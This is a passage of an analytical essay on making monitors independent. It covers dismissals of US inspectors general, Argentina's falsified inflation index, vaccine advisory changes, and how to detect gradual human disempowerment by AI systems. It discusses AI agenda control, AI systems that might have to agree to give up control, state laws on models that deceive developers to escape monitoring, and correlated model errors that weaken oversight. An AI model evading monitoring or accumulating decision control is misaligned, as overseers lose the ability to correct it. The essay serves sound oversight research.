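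The case for several monitors depends heavily on who can dismiss their heads. Suppose each of three monitors has a 10 percent chance of failing to report problems in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that all three fail in the same year is then 0.1 percent. But if the same president can dismiss all three heads, and does so one year in 20, that chance rises to about 5 percent. A single monitor with legal protection and a 2 percent chance of failing would be more reliable. Dismissal is a common-cause failure in this case because agencies whose heads answer to one person are not politically independent of each other.

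### Seventeen inspectors general

Most large US agencies have an inspector general, who looks for fraud, waste and misconduct inside the agency. On 24 January 2025, President Trump dismissed 17 of them with identical two-sentence emails that cited "changing priorities," according to AccessWDUN (2025). The dismissals included all but two of the cabinet agencies' inspectors general. The dismissed inspectors general monitored different agencies, so they were not duplicates, but working in separate offices did not protect them from being dismissed by the same president.

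The law requires a president to give Congress 30 days' notice and specific reasons before removing an inspector general. Trump did neither, and eight of those he dismissed sued. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*, Judge Ana Reyes found in September 2025 that Trump had almost certainly broken the law. She declined to reinstate the inspectors general because he could give the notice and lawfully dismiss them again a month later. By then he had nominated replacements for four of the eight. Reyes postponed other questions, including back pay, until the Supreme Court ruled on the president's power to dismiss officials, and the case was still open in July 2026.

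A notice requirement can give Congress time to object, but a president can wait out the notice period, and one president ignored the requirement without being delayed.

### The Supreme Court's two rulings

Members of many US commissions had stronger protection. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has five commissioners with seven-year terms, and by law a president could remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office." The Supreme Court upheld that rule in *Humphrey's Executor* in 1935. Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democrats in March 2025 without citing any of these causes, and one of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued.

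On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor* by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the Constitution gives the executive power to the president alone, so the president must be able to remove those who exercise it for him. The FTC exercises that power by making binding rules, deciding cases against companies and suing in federal court. The dissenters, led by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, answered that the Constitution has no provision on removal and that the founders disagreed about it.

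Roberts also argued, on practical grounds, that voters know whom to blame when one person controls the government, and that spreading out power also spreads out accountability. The general case for having one body in charge is similar. Roberts added that a commission free of the president is still political, because it tends to become more dependent on Congress. That is a serious objection to calling such a commission neutral, but a weaker objection to using it as a second monitor, because a body that depends on Congress and a body that depends on the president are less likely to yield to the same pressure.

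According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the members of dozens of commissions now probably serve at the president's pleasure. A commission with members from both parties had a little redundancy, because a minority-party member could see the same files as the majority and publicly disagree. Dismissals left the FTC with two commissioners, both from the president's party, the National Law Review notes.

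Congress could respond by requiring a supermajority vote before a commission acts, which would give the minority members a veto for as long as there were any. That might restrain a commission that makes rules, but it would be a poor design for a monitor, because either party could suppress a warning that needed votes from both. Letting any two members publish would be better.

Roberts left more room for bodies that only investigate and report. He wrote that Congress may set up independent agencies to help with its own functions, and cited an earlier decision that treated "investigative and informative" powers as an aid to legislation. The Court did not say exactly which powers such an agency may have, but a monitor that cannot punish anyone probably has a better chance of keeping its independence than one that can bring cases itself. Congress therefore has to weigh independence against enforcement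 power, because the bank insurer's experience with Washington Mutual showed that a warning may achieve little when another agency has the power to act on it.

On the same day, the Supreme Court ruled differently on the central bank in *Trump v. Cook* (2026). Trump had tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, in August 2025 over an allegation of mortgage fraud. By five votes to four, the Court let her stay in office while the case continues, because he had not given her the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline. The Court also held that her protection against dismissal is constitutional, because the early national banks that Congress chartered in 1791 and 1816 had also been largely free of presidential control.

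The opinion explains how a threat can politicize an institution without anyone losing a job. Roberts wrote that if any alleged misstep were enough for dismissal, the threat would weigh on a governor "as he decided what to say and how to vote." The same reasoning surely applies to a statistician or an inspector, but the exception depends on the history of central banking, which most monitors don't share.

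The staff who do the monitoring may still be protected from dismissal. In *Comey v. United States Department of Justice*, Furman (2026), a federal district judge, ruled in October that the Constitution allows Congress to limit the dismissal of ordinary federal prosecutors. Other courts are still deciding similar cases. In *Judge allows challenge to Trump administration’s Article II firing of immigration judge*, Wagner (2026) reported on 4 December that another judge had allowed a dismissed immigration judge's suit to proceed. If these protections survive, a president could replace the head of a statistical office at will but not everyone who would have to cooperate in changing its figures.

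### Argentina's consumer prices

Argentina shows how much cooperation it takes to politicize a statistic, and what outsiders can do about it. Inflation passed 12 percent in 2006, and price controls failed to contain it. In January 2007 the government took control of INDEC, the national statistics institute, and dismissed the people responsible for the consumer price index. Official inflation stayed below 10 percent that year, while expected inflation in surveys reached 30 percent by December.

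Many people noticed within a year. Economists and private firms began tracking small baskets of goods, and some provincial governments published price indexes that disagreed with INDEC's. The government replied that these samples were small and unrepresentative. The objection was reasonable, since a consultancy that checks prices in only a few shops can easily be wrong.

Cavallo (2013), in *Online and Official Price Indexes*, found a way to answer that objection. Every day from October 2007 to March 2011, his software recorded all the prices on the website of Argentina's largest supermarket, and he combined them using INDEC's weights. He used a similar method for a supermarket in each of four other countries where he had no reason to suspect the official figures.

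| Country | Average annual inflation online | Official figure for similar goods |
|---|---|---|
| Chile | 3.0% | 3.2% |
| Venezuela | 27.4% | 29.4% |
| Argentina | 20.1% | 8.4% |

The online indexes for Brazil and Colombia also came close to the official ones. Argentina's did not, and the gap remained when Cavallo used another supermarket, looked only at goods under price controls, or copied the official basket of basic foods item by item. When farmers blocked the roads in March 2008, online food prices jumped, but the official food index barely moved.

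Official inflation rose and fell with online inflation, at about a third of its level. Cavallo suspected that someone was reducing the final number, which only a handful of people at INDEC would see, rather than altering thousands of individual prices. If so, a large professional staff offers less protection than it seems, because most of its members can do honest work and someone else can still change the figure at the end.

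The government then tried to stop economists from publishing competing estimates. In February 2011, it sent them letters that imposed large fines and threatened jail if they continued. Stocker (2011) names four consultancies that the government fined that April, along with Graciela Bevacqua, a former INDEC official. Euromoney's *Argentine government cracks down on economic consultancies* reports a fine of 500,000 pesos, about $122,000, for a firm that put inflation at around 25 percent when INDEC put it at about 9. Most of the threatened economists stopped publishing. Seven provinces, which relied on tax money from the national government, announced that they would stop too.

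Two kinds of monitor were harder to silence. Opposition members of Congress, who had parliamentary immunity, began publishing an average of the private estimates without naming the firms behind them. Cavallo was working at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, so he could collect prices without being in the country.

For many purposes, the public had a usable substitute for the official figures. The government itself raised the minimum wage by about 25 percent in both 2011 and 2012, which makes little sense if inflation was 9 percent. In *Learning from Potentially Biased Statistics*, Cavallo, Cruces and Perez-Truglia (2016) found that households used the official figures but adjusted for their bias, roughly as a statistician would.

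But the substitutes could not fully replace official statistics. The goods in Cavallo's index made up less than half of the official basket, and his poverty estimates still needed INDEC's income survey. He estimated that 25.9 percent of people were poor, compared with 9.9 percent officially. A private index also could not replace the official one in the terms of the government's inflation-linked bonds, so the government could keep paying less interest. The Wilson Center adds that the rival indexes, which spread to growth, poverty and crime, caused confusion about the state of the country.

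Correction took much longer than detection. The International Monetary Fund censured Argentina in February 2013, six years after the takeover. It threatened to suspend or expel the country if the figures did not improve by September, but in December it postponed any action, according to MercoPress (2013). An Argentine appeals court threw out fines on the forecasters, but INDEC got new management only after the government lost the 2015 election. The new president, Mauricio Macri, suspended the figures for several months while INDEC rebuilt them.

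Political interference with Argentina's price index has partly returned. INDEC's director, Marco Lavagna, resigned in February 2026 after the economy minister blocked an update to the index. The Rio Times' *The Thermometer War* reports that the index still uses a basket from 2004 that includes fax machines. Lavagna was among the economists the earlier government pursued for publishing alternative figures, according to the Buenos Aires Times (2026). The public knows the basket is outdated, but this may be harder to correct than a forged number because an official can always defend the choice of basket as a technical judgment.

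### The US labor statistics commissioner

On 1 August 2025, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) reported that employers had added only 73,000 jobs in July, and it cut its earlier figures for May and June by a total of 258,000. The same day, Trump said without offering evidence that the numbers were rigged, and he dismissed the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer. The law gives commissioners a four-year term but no protection from removal.

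Trump announced this interference himself, so nobody had to uncover it. It was harder to know whether the next figures would be honest. BLS has a large career staff, and the commissioner does not calculate the estimates. A month later, under an acting commissioner from that staff, the bureau reported that only 22,000 jobs had been added in August and that the country had lost jobs in June. These figures were bad news for Trump, which is evidence that the bureau was still independent. The bureau also announced that employment growth in the year to March 2025 had been overstated by about 911,000 jobs, but this is weaker evidence, since most of that year was under President Biden and the White House used the revision to criticize the bureau.

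The Senate's power to confirm commissioners also mattered. Trump's first nominee, E. J. Antoni of the Heritage Foundation, had suggested suspending the monthly jobs report, and the White House withdrew the nomination after Republican senators expressed doubts. In January 2026 Trump instead chose Brett Matsumoto, an economist from the bureau.

During the government shutdown that began on 1 October 2025, private data could only partly replace the official figures. BLS published nothing on employment for seven weeks. The payroll company ADP had estimated that private employers lost 32,000 jobs in September, but the delayed official report showed a gain of 119,000 jobs in the whole economy. The two sources cover different employers and often disagree in a given month, so neither number proves the other wrong. BLS never surveyed households in October, so there is no official unemployment rate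 for that month. ADP could not supply one, because people without jobs don't appear on a payroll.

Private figures also depend on the official ones. ADP adjusts its estimates to match a BLS count based on employers' tax records, because its own customers are not a representative sample. If BLS falsified that count, ADP would gradually copy the error.

States may be a better check. Employers report their payrolls to state agencies for unemployment insurance, and those reports cover more than 95 percent of US jobs. A commissioner who overstated job growth by 50,000 a month would be off by 600,000 jobs after a year, and state officials hold the records that would show it. But these records arrive months after the jobs report that influences markets and elections, and they don't measure the unemployment rate.

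Outsiders can expose a large falsification quickly, but a small one may be invisible to everyone except the official statisticians. Argentina's official supermarket index fell about 11 percent behind the online one in a single year. If a US government reported inflation of 2.5 percent when the true rate was 3, the gap would take about four years to reach 2 percent, and Cavallo's online index differed from Venezuela's official rate by that much without any known manipulation. Protecting the official body is therefore more useful for catching small distortions than adding outside estimates.

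### US vaccine advice

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices is a panel of outside experts who review the evidence on vaccines and advise the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). On 9 June 2025, the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 members and appointed replacements, several of them critics of existing vaccine policy. He presented this as freeing a captured monitor, saying the old committee had conflicts of interest and had become a rubber stamp. His critics said the committee had been honest and that he was politicizing it. The public could not easily tell who was right from the dismissals alone.

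Other bodies could review the same evidence, which helped. The American Academy of Pediatrics had published its own vaccine recommendations for decades and had coordinated them with the CDC's since the 1990s. In August 2025, about ten weeks after the dismissals, it published a separate schedule. The academy recommended COVID vaccination for all children aged 6 to 23 months, while the CDC no longer recommended it for all healthy children. Obstetricians and family doctors issued advice through their own societies, and a new project at the University of Minnesota reviewed recent studies for anyone to use. In September, California, Oregon, Washington and Hawaii issued joint recommendations, and a group of northeastern states began to coordinate.

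The two sets of advice moved further apart. In December the new committee voted to stop recommending that every baby get a hepatitis B vaccine at birth. In January 2026 the CDC, which had recommended vaccinating all children against 17 diseases, cut the number to 11, while the academy kept its longer list. In March, in a suit brought by the academy and other medical groups, a federal judge in Boston put on hold the new schedule and most of Kennedy's appointments to the committee.

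A parent with a good pediatrician thus had a substitute almost at once, but the substitute was less complete for people who depended on programs that the law ties to the federal committee. The committee's votes determine which vaccines the government buys for about half of American children and which ones private insurers must cover. The main insurers' association voluntarily promised to keep covering every vaccine on the old list, but only until the end of 2026. Some states allowed pharmacists to give only the vaccines that the committee recommended, so in the autumn of 2025 the pharmacy chain CVS at first required prescriptions for COVID shots in some states and did not offer them in a few others. Many states have since changed their rules to refer to medical societies or to their own health departments.

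The state alliances also made vaccine advice depend more on where people live. While western states endorsed more vaccines than the CDC did, Florida's surgeon general announced a plan to end all school vaccine requirements. Someone who trusts neither party could reasonably see the competing advice as a political disagreement, even if the evidence favored one side.

Kennedy encouraged that view by pointing out that the academy receives donations from vaccine makers. In December 2025 his department cut several of the academy's grants, and a judge later ordered it to restore them. A society that relies on federal grants risks losing money by disagreeing with the government, even without fines like those Argentina's government imposed on forecasters.

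Like ADP, the substitutes depend partly on federal data. The academy and the states can reinterpret evidence, but much of the US data on infections and side effects comes from systems that the CDC runs or pays for. If those systems deteriorated, every American adviser would have less to work with. Data from other countries would help, though governments can be selective about those too. The administration, for example, defended its shorter schedule partly by comparing it with Denmark's.

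### Where to put the second monitor

The three episodes, together with the inspectors general, suggest that it matters more where a second monitor sits than how many there are.

| Where the other monitor sits | How a national government can still put pressure on it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The same executive | Dismissing its head | 17 inspectors general in one day |
| Provinces or states | Withholding money | Seven Argentine provinces stopped publishing prices |
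| The legislature | Winning a majority there | Argentine opposition members published private estimates |
| Another country | Very little | Cavallo collected prices from the United States |
| Private bodies | Fines, lawsuits and lost grants | Argentine consultancies mostly stopped publishing |

Overlap among agencies within one executive branch catches ordinary mistakes and can produce useful dissent, as it did over Iraq's aluminum tubes, but it gives little protection against a president who wants a particular answer. Monitors outside that branch give more protection, but they usually have less access to data and no power to make anyone act on their findings.

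States and provinces with their own revenue are probably the best of these, since they also have their own staff, legal powers and records. American states could issue vaccine advice that the national government disliked, while Argentina's provinces found it harder to keep publishing prices. Money may not fully explain the difference. The American states that broke with the CDC mostly had governors from the opposing party, and fewer might have done so if the president had had more allies in the states.

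A legislature can give a monitor both legal authority and some independence from the president. The Government Accountability Office already works for Congress, and *Slaughter* appears to allow more bodies like it. They would be weakest when the president's party controls Congress and its leaders would find a report unwelcome.

Foreign monitors are the hardest for a government to silence, but they may also be the easiest to ignore. The International Monetary Fund could impose sanctions on Argentina but hesitated to do so. Private bodies can act quickly and need no permission to start, but they have to earn the public's trust without a legal mandate. Cavallo offers a good model for earning it. He tested his index in countries with reliable statistics, which was possible only because some governments had produced honest official figures.

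The case is therefore strongest for having one authoritative body do the monitoring and several others check that it remains honest. A government could have a single official price index or vaccine schedule, with a well-funded staff, and still let state agencies and Congress's auditors hold enough of the underlying data to recalculate it. Laws that refer to the official figure or schedule could also name a fallback. When the federal vaccine committee changed, states had to rewrite their pharmacy rules in a hurry, and some had not finished when parents were already looking for a dose.

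## What monitors of human influence over AI-run systems would have to detect

Outsiders could show that Argentina's official inflation rate was false because anyone can collect supermarket prices. There is no comparable figure to collect for how much influence people have over the economy, culture and government, so a monitor of gradual disempowerment would first have to decide what to measure.

### How people could lose influence without a takeover

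*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well because people deliberately steer them and because these systems need people to function. People steer them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, for example. A government that depends on its citizens' taxes and labor also cannot ignore them for long. If AI systems do people's work better and more cheaply, people lose both kinds of influence.

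This can happen without any AI system seeking power, through decisions that can each be sensible for whoever makes them. A company that insists on human approval for every investment may lose business to one that does not, and a country may automate its administration to keep up with a rival.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people remain comfortable or even grow richer, but AI systems make more and more of the decisions. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy is nominally rich. Existing poverty statistics would reveal absolute disempowerment, but perhaps too late to reverse it. Relative disempowerment is much harder to notice because the usual signs of trouble, such as falling output, would be missing.

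A remedy in one field can also hide a loss in another. If a government taxed AI profits and paid everyone an income, household spending would hold up and economic statisticians would report good news. But the government would no longer need taxes from its citizens, who would depend on it for their income.

All of this is a forecast. Kulveit and colleagues note that labor has received about 60 percent of US GDP for over a century and that consumers account for about 70 percent of spending, so there is no sign in either figure that the loss of human influence has begun.

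### Measures for three fields

Kulveit and colleagues propose measures for each field. The last column of the table adds a likely difficulty with each set.

| Field | Proposed measures | Likely difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | AI's share of GDP; share of major company decisions that AI systems mainly make; how much AI systems spend unsupervised | Companies may not record who really made a decision |
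| Culture | Share of popular content that people mainly create; number and depth of relationships between people and AI systems | Many works mix human and AI contributions |
| Politics | Complexity of laws; AI's role in courts, policymaking and security; how well democratic mechanisms still affect outcomes | People wrote complex laws long before AI, and security services keep secrets |

Measuring AI's share of GDP would require a new category in the national accounts, which divide income mainly between labor and capital and count AI systems' earnings as capital. Kulveit and colleagues also want to track how changes in one field affect the others, for instance by measuring how much AI systems take part in lobbying.

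They concede that many of these systems have no external reference point. A statistician who finds that people create 70 percent of popular songs cannot tell whether that share is too low, or how far it is from the point where human influence would be hard to recover.

### Who can decide the outcome

Alvin Moon and Benjamin Boudreaux of RAND, a US research institute, start from decisions instead. Their paper *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (2026) uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn their members' preferences into a joint choice. A coalition is decisive if the group adopts whatever all of the coalition's members prefer, even when everybody else disagrees. A decisive coalition is minimal if it would stop being decisive if any member left.

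Suppose five officials decide by majority vote how a city spends its housing budget. Any three of them form a minimal decisive coalition, so there are ten such coalitions. The table shows what happens as the city brings in AI systems.

| Who decides | Minimal coalitions | Members in each | Coalitions with only people | Coalitions with only AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five officials | 10 | 3 | 10 | 0 |
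| Three officials, after software replaces two | 3 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Three officials and two AI systems | 10 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Two officials and three AI systems | 10 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Five officials, choosing among plans that an AI system has approved | 10 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them. The city needs all three measures. When software replaces two officials, every coalition still consists of people, but two people are now enough to decide. When AI systems take two or three of the five seats, the number and size of the coalitions stay the same and only their membership changes. With three AI seats, the officials need at least one AI system's agreement to pass anything.

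The last row is an example of what Moon and Boudreaux call agenda control. The officials cast all the votes, but they can vote only on plans the AI system has approved, so the system belongs to every decisive coalition. A monitor that counted only votes would detect no change.

In the model, the erosion of human agency reaches its endpoint when a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. One AI system that decided everything, including the housing budget, would be such a coalition. But so would a human dictator, or five officials who can act only unanimously, so a monitor would have to check who the members are.

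The city's public voting rules don't show how much influence its officials really have, because an official who approves whatever the software recommends still counts as a voter. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override an AI system's recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many tasks the system handles. RAND is developing "agency audits" that would assess how each new model might affect human decision-making.

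### When more AI use means more influence

Most of these measures would rise or fall with the use of AI, but using AI does not always reduce a person's influence. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a January 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, makes this objection to many of the proposals. In the post's example, if all programmers let AI write their code, they have not necessarily lost any power that matters, and many would say they had gained some. Boudreaux himself can now build apps and simulations that he never expected to be able to make, but he also worries that he tends to accept whatever the model gives him.

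Override rates have the same ambiguity. Suppose benefits officials overrode 10 percent of an AI system's recommendations last year and 2 percent this year. The system's error rate may have fallen from 12 percent to 2.4 percent, with officials still catching five-sixths of the errors. Or the error rate may still be 12 percent, with officials now catching only one-sixth of the errors.

Planting errors in an AI system's recommendations would show whether officials are rubber-stamping them. If a monitor planted 300 faulty recommendations, attentive officials would reject about 250 and inattentive ones about 50. The LessWrong post proposes a test of this kind. A reader replied that it would mostly catch the failures its designers expected, and that officials may recognize an error but stay silent for fear of liability. The test could detect that silence if it recorded what officials did about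 each error rather than whether they noticed it.

The post also suggests interviewing AI users about whether they feel disempowered. Interviews could help explain a change in the statistics, but they are a poor way to detect disempowerment because, as Boudreaux expects, it might feel like convenience or relief. The post also suggests checking whether people can predict what a system will do. An artist who can realize a particular vision has more influence over the result than one who picks the best of twenty images a model happened to produce.

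### Adding up small changes

The argument for redundancy in detection was about distinct events that somebody could later confirm, such as when an inspector reports a contaminated batch and that one report is enough to justify a recall. But even a perfectly accurate report that one office lets software decide parking appeals is almost no evidence of whether people are losing influence over their government.

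Skumanich and Kim (2026), in *Post-Deployment Observability as a Foundation for Well-Being-Aligned Human–AI Co-Evolution*, give the example of an organization where several teams use the same writing assistant and each finds its output appropriate. Only someone who compares the teams' documents over time would see that they increasingly share the same structure. Skumanich and Kim propose, but do not test, a system for institutions to look for such patterns in aggregate use, without tracking individuals or inspecting the model. People would interpret the patterns.

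To see how much this changes the value of additional agencies, suppose the share of decisions that people make falls by one percentage point a year in each of 16 fields, such as lending, hiring and school admissions. A different agency surveys each field. The measured change between any two surveys of a field has a typical error (standard deviation) of two points, and the errors are independent. The next table gives the chance that the agencies notice the decline.

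| Rule for raising the alarm | Detection probability | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| One agency, comparing surveys a year apart | 13% | 5% |
| Any one of 16 agencies, each using that standard | 88% | 56% |
| Any one of 16, with a stricter standard for each | 19% | 5% |
| Average of all 16 | 64% | 5% |
| One agency, comparing surveys four years apart | 64% | 5% |

The any-one rule worked well for the payroll agencies but does badly here. It either produces constant false alarms or, with a standard strict enough to avoid them, detects little more than a single agency would. Averaging does much better because it partly cancels the agencies' errors while preserving the decline, which is the same everywhere.

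A single agency could do just as well by waiting four years, so the other 15 mainly provide the warning three years earlier. That matters if the decline becomes hard to reverse, and Boudreaux gives several reasons why it might. People may lose the skills they would need to take decisions back, and removing AI systems from many institutions at once would be costly. In the extreme case, the AI systems would have to agree to give up control.

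Averaging across agencies can miss a loss concentrated in one field. If people's share of lending decisions fell by eight points in a year and nothing else changed, the average would reveal the fall only 26 percent of the time. A rule that raises an alarm when any one agency's measure meets the stricter standard would catch it 90 percent of the time. Agencies should therefore keep their own alarms as well as contribute to a combined average.

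Small losses can also do more harm together than their sum suggests. Suppose people can stop a harmful policy as workers, as consumers or as voters, and each method fails one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all three fail together once in 1,000 times. If each comes to fail three times in ten, they fail together 27 times in 1,000. A labor agency, a consumer agency and an election monitor would each report that its method still usually works. Kulveit and colleagues expect weakness in one field to spread to the others, so the increase might be larger.

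Governments would also lose their best way of checking the monitors, capture-recapture, because it needs lists of separate cases that two monitors can match, and a slow trend provides none. Some tests can create separate cases artificially, such as planting errors or, as Moon and Boudreaux recommend, assessing whether an organization could restore human decision-making if it had to. For example, a hospital could switch off its scheduling software for a day to see whether the staff can still run the wards. If they cannot, the problem would be clear without a theory of disempowerment.

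### What a common definition would add

Averaging the agencies' figures works only if they measure the same thing. If a bank regulator counts a loan as an AI decision only when no employee signs it, while a labor agency also counts loans that an employee signs without reading, the average means little. Payroll inspectors had less need to agree in advance on what to count because any of them could show the others an underpaid worker.

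Researchers do not yet agree on what control means. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) found that much of the literature on losing control never defines control. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By that definition, patients in a hospital where AI systems make every treatment decision might keep control, as long as they can still choose their goals and usually achieve them. In Moon and Boudreaux's model, these patients would have lost their place in the decisive coalitions.

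A single number for human influence would also not show who has it. Chin and colleagues stress that one group can be in control of a situation while another is not. If a company uses AI to run its warehouses, its managers may gain control while its workers lose it.

Agencies that use a common definition will all miss the same kinds of AI decisions. This does little harm to the measurement of a trend as long as the proportion they miss stays constant. Suppose agencies recognize 60 percent of the decisions that AI systems make. If AI's true share of all decisions rises from 10 to 20 percent, they will report a rise from 6 to 12 percent, which is still a doubling. But if AI becomes a standard part of office software and agencies then recognize only 30 percent of its decisions, they will report 6 percent both times.

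This adds to the case for having one body responsible for the main figure and others able to recalculate it. The agencies could all report one common measure, which that body would add up without changing the definition every year. They could also keep different measures of their own to look for what the common one misses.

### Who watches now

No existing body has the job of tracking human influence as a whole, but several watch parts of it.

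| Monitor | What it can see | What it probably misses |
|---|---|---|
| Labor and business statistics offices | Jobs, wages, labor's share of income, whether firms use AI | Who makes decisions inside a firm |
| AI safety institutes | What models can do, mostly in tests around the time of release | What happens when thousands of organizations rely on them |
| AI companies' usage reports | What people ask the company's own models to do | Rival models, and what people do with the answers |
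| State offices for AI incidents | Serious incidents that developers report | Lawful, gradual delegation |
| *Tracking AI Influence*, a website | Public indicators from several fields | Anything its sources miss |

The clearest overlap is in data on AI use at work. Statistics offices ask employers whether they use AI, while AI companies can see the tasks that people give their models. The two sources fail in different ways, since an employer may not know what its staff do with a chatbot, and an AI company may not know whether a user is at work. If employers reported no change while AI companies recorded rapid growth, there would be good reason to investigate. The comparison would be hard, however, because the statistics offices count firms while the AI companies count conversations.

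AI safety institutes and the companies' own safety teams also overlap, because both test new models. Moon and Boudreaux argue that existing evaluations cover capabilities, safety and alignment, but not how AI affects who makes decisions. Adding another evaluator of the same kind would not fill that gap.

*Tracking AI Influence* has the broadest aim. It gathers indicators of AI's influence on the economy, culture and society, along with recent news, and cites the fear of gradual disempowerment as its reason. A site like this can put small changes from different fields side by side, which none of the official bodies is required to do. But compiling other people's figures does not add an independent search, and a website cannot compel a company to answer questions.

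The widest gaps are in politics and inside organizations. None of these monitors routinely counts how many official decisions AI systems effectively make, or how often the responsible official disagrees. The existing figures have weaknesses that Chin and colleagues list among the ways a control system can fail to sense its surroundings, including bias, too little detail, and delay. Labor's share of income is too coarse to show that one ministry has automated its appeals. It can also lag behind events, since it might hold steady for years while people keep their jobs and salaries but merely approve what software has decided.

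### Three state laws on AI incidents

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law that requires AI developers to report serious incidents to the state. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three as versions of one template. The Daily Herald reported that when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law, he said Congress and the president should have passed something similar but had been unwilling. So the states created overlapping monitors partly because there was no national one.

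The table draws on the text of three laws: the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Signed; in force on 1 January 2027 | Signed; in force on 1 January 2027 |
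| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The emergency management agency and the attorney general |
| Usual deadline | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after having good reason to believe it happened | 72 hours after having good reason to believe it happened |
| Where officials may send a report | Legislature, governor, federal government, "appropriate state agencies" | "Other governmental entities" | Legislature, governor, federal government, "appropriate State agencies" |
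| Annual public summary starts | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |

In all three states, companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations must report, although only those with annual revenue above $500 million can be fined for failing to do so. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The states also use the same definition of a critical safety incident. It covers death or injury resulting from the theft of a model, tampering with it, or loss of control over it, as well as harm from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it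 and shows that catastrophic risk is materially higher.

Because the definition is the same, officials who exchanged reports could easily compare them and notice if a company had told New York about an incident but not Illinois. But no state has to share its reports with another, and only New York's wording seems broad enough to clearly allow it. California and Illinois could both send reports to the federal government, where an agency could compare them, but neither has to.

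The public will not be able to compare the states' reports, because they are exempt from public-records laws and the annual summaries contain only anonymized totals. If California reported five incidents and New York reported four, readers could not tell whether the total was five, nine, or something in between. The Justice Department's two lists of police killings at least included dates and places that could be matched. The states could fix this by giving each incident a shared number, which would not reveal the company's name.

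Even if states shared every incident report, they would mostly be comparing reports from the same developer. If its staff overlook an incident or decide that it does not qualify, every state misses it. Members of the public can also submit reports, in California through Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* portal, but officials do not have to review them. California and Illinois provide a better second source by protecting safety employees who warn the authorities about a catastrophic risk.

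From 2028, Illinois will also require large developers to hire an independent auditor each year. The auditor must check whether the company follows its published safety framework, which must explain how the company identifies incidents. But the audit requirement does not cover the separate section on incident reports, so an auditor might approve a good procedure without checking whether the company reported everything it found. The company also chooses and pays the auditor, though it cannot make the payment depend on the result.

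All three laws let a state accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule, if one ever exists. New York would still require a copy of each report. California and Illinois could accept a federal rule that did not require companies to report anything to the state, and might then know only what the federal government chose to share.

Incident reporting in all three states would miss gradual disempowerment, because every critical safety incident is an event rather than a gradual change. A benefits agency that let an AI system decide nine claims in ten would not have to report anything. Large developers must also send each state regular summaries, usually every three months, of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their own internal use of AI. These could reveal a trend, but only within AI companies and only for catastrophic risks. New York's office may consider asking for further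 information if it would promote safety and transparency, but the law covers AI developers, while the banks, hospitals and government offices that use AI make most of the decisions about what to delegate.

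## How shared AI models, data and suppliers make monitors less independent

California, New York and Illinois will learn about AI incidents mostly from the same few developers, so their three offices are less independent than their separate laws suggest. AI can also link monitors that have nothing else in common. Two inspectorates in different cities may use the same model to pick out suspicious files, rely on the same laboratory's figures, or buy software under the same government contract. US agencies already use AI for fraud detection, for deciding which cases to examine first and for border inspections, according to FedTech's *Tech Trends 2026* (2025).

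### How often AI models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two language models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, using multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards.

| Questions | Models | Same wrong answer when both err | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12,032, mostly with ten options | 349 | 42% | 13% |
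| 14,042, with four options | 71 | 60% | 33% |

Models from the same company agreed slightly more often. More accurate models also tended to have mistakes more like each other's, even when the models came from different companies. Two agencies that each buy the best model available will therefore tend to have similar blind spots.

How often both models are wrong matters more to a monitor, and these percentages don't show it. If the only question is whether to flag a file, two models that both miss a fraud always give the same answer. In one extreme case from the study, a Google model and one from Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, were wrong on the same questions about 22 percent of the time, and almost always gave the same wrong answer. Two independent models that each erred on 22 percent of questions would both be wrong on about 5 percent. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly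 stated connection between the two models, so a buyer could easily have taken them for two separate opinions.

Kim and colleagues also simulated employers who use AI to screen job applicants. Each of 20 employers picked a model at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. About 20 percent of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3 percent if the employers had chosen interviewees at random. Some of those applicants were presumably a poor fit, so not every shared rejection was a mistake.

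*The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) tested four models on 3,000 yes-or-no questions about writing systems, and all four gave the same wrong answer to 172 of them, or 5.7 percent. If the models had equal error rates and erred independently, each would have to get about 49 percent of the questions wrong to produce that many shared errors, which is barely better than guessing.

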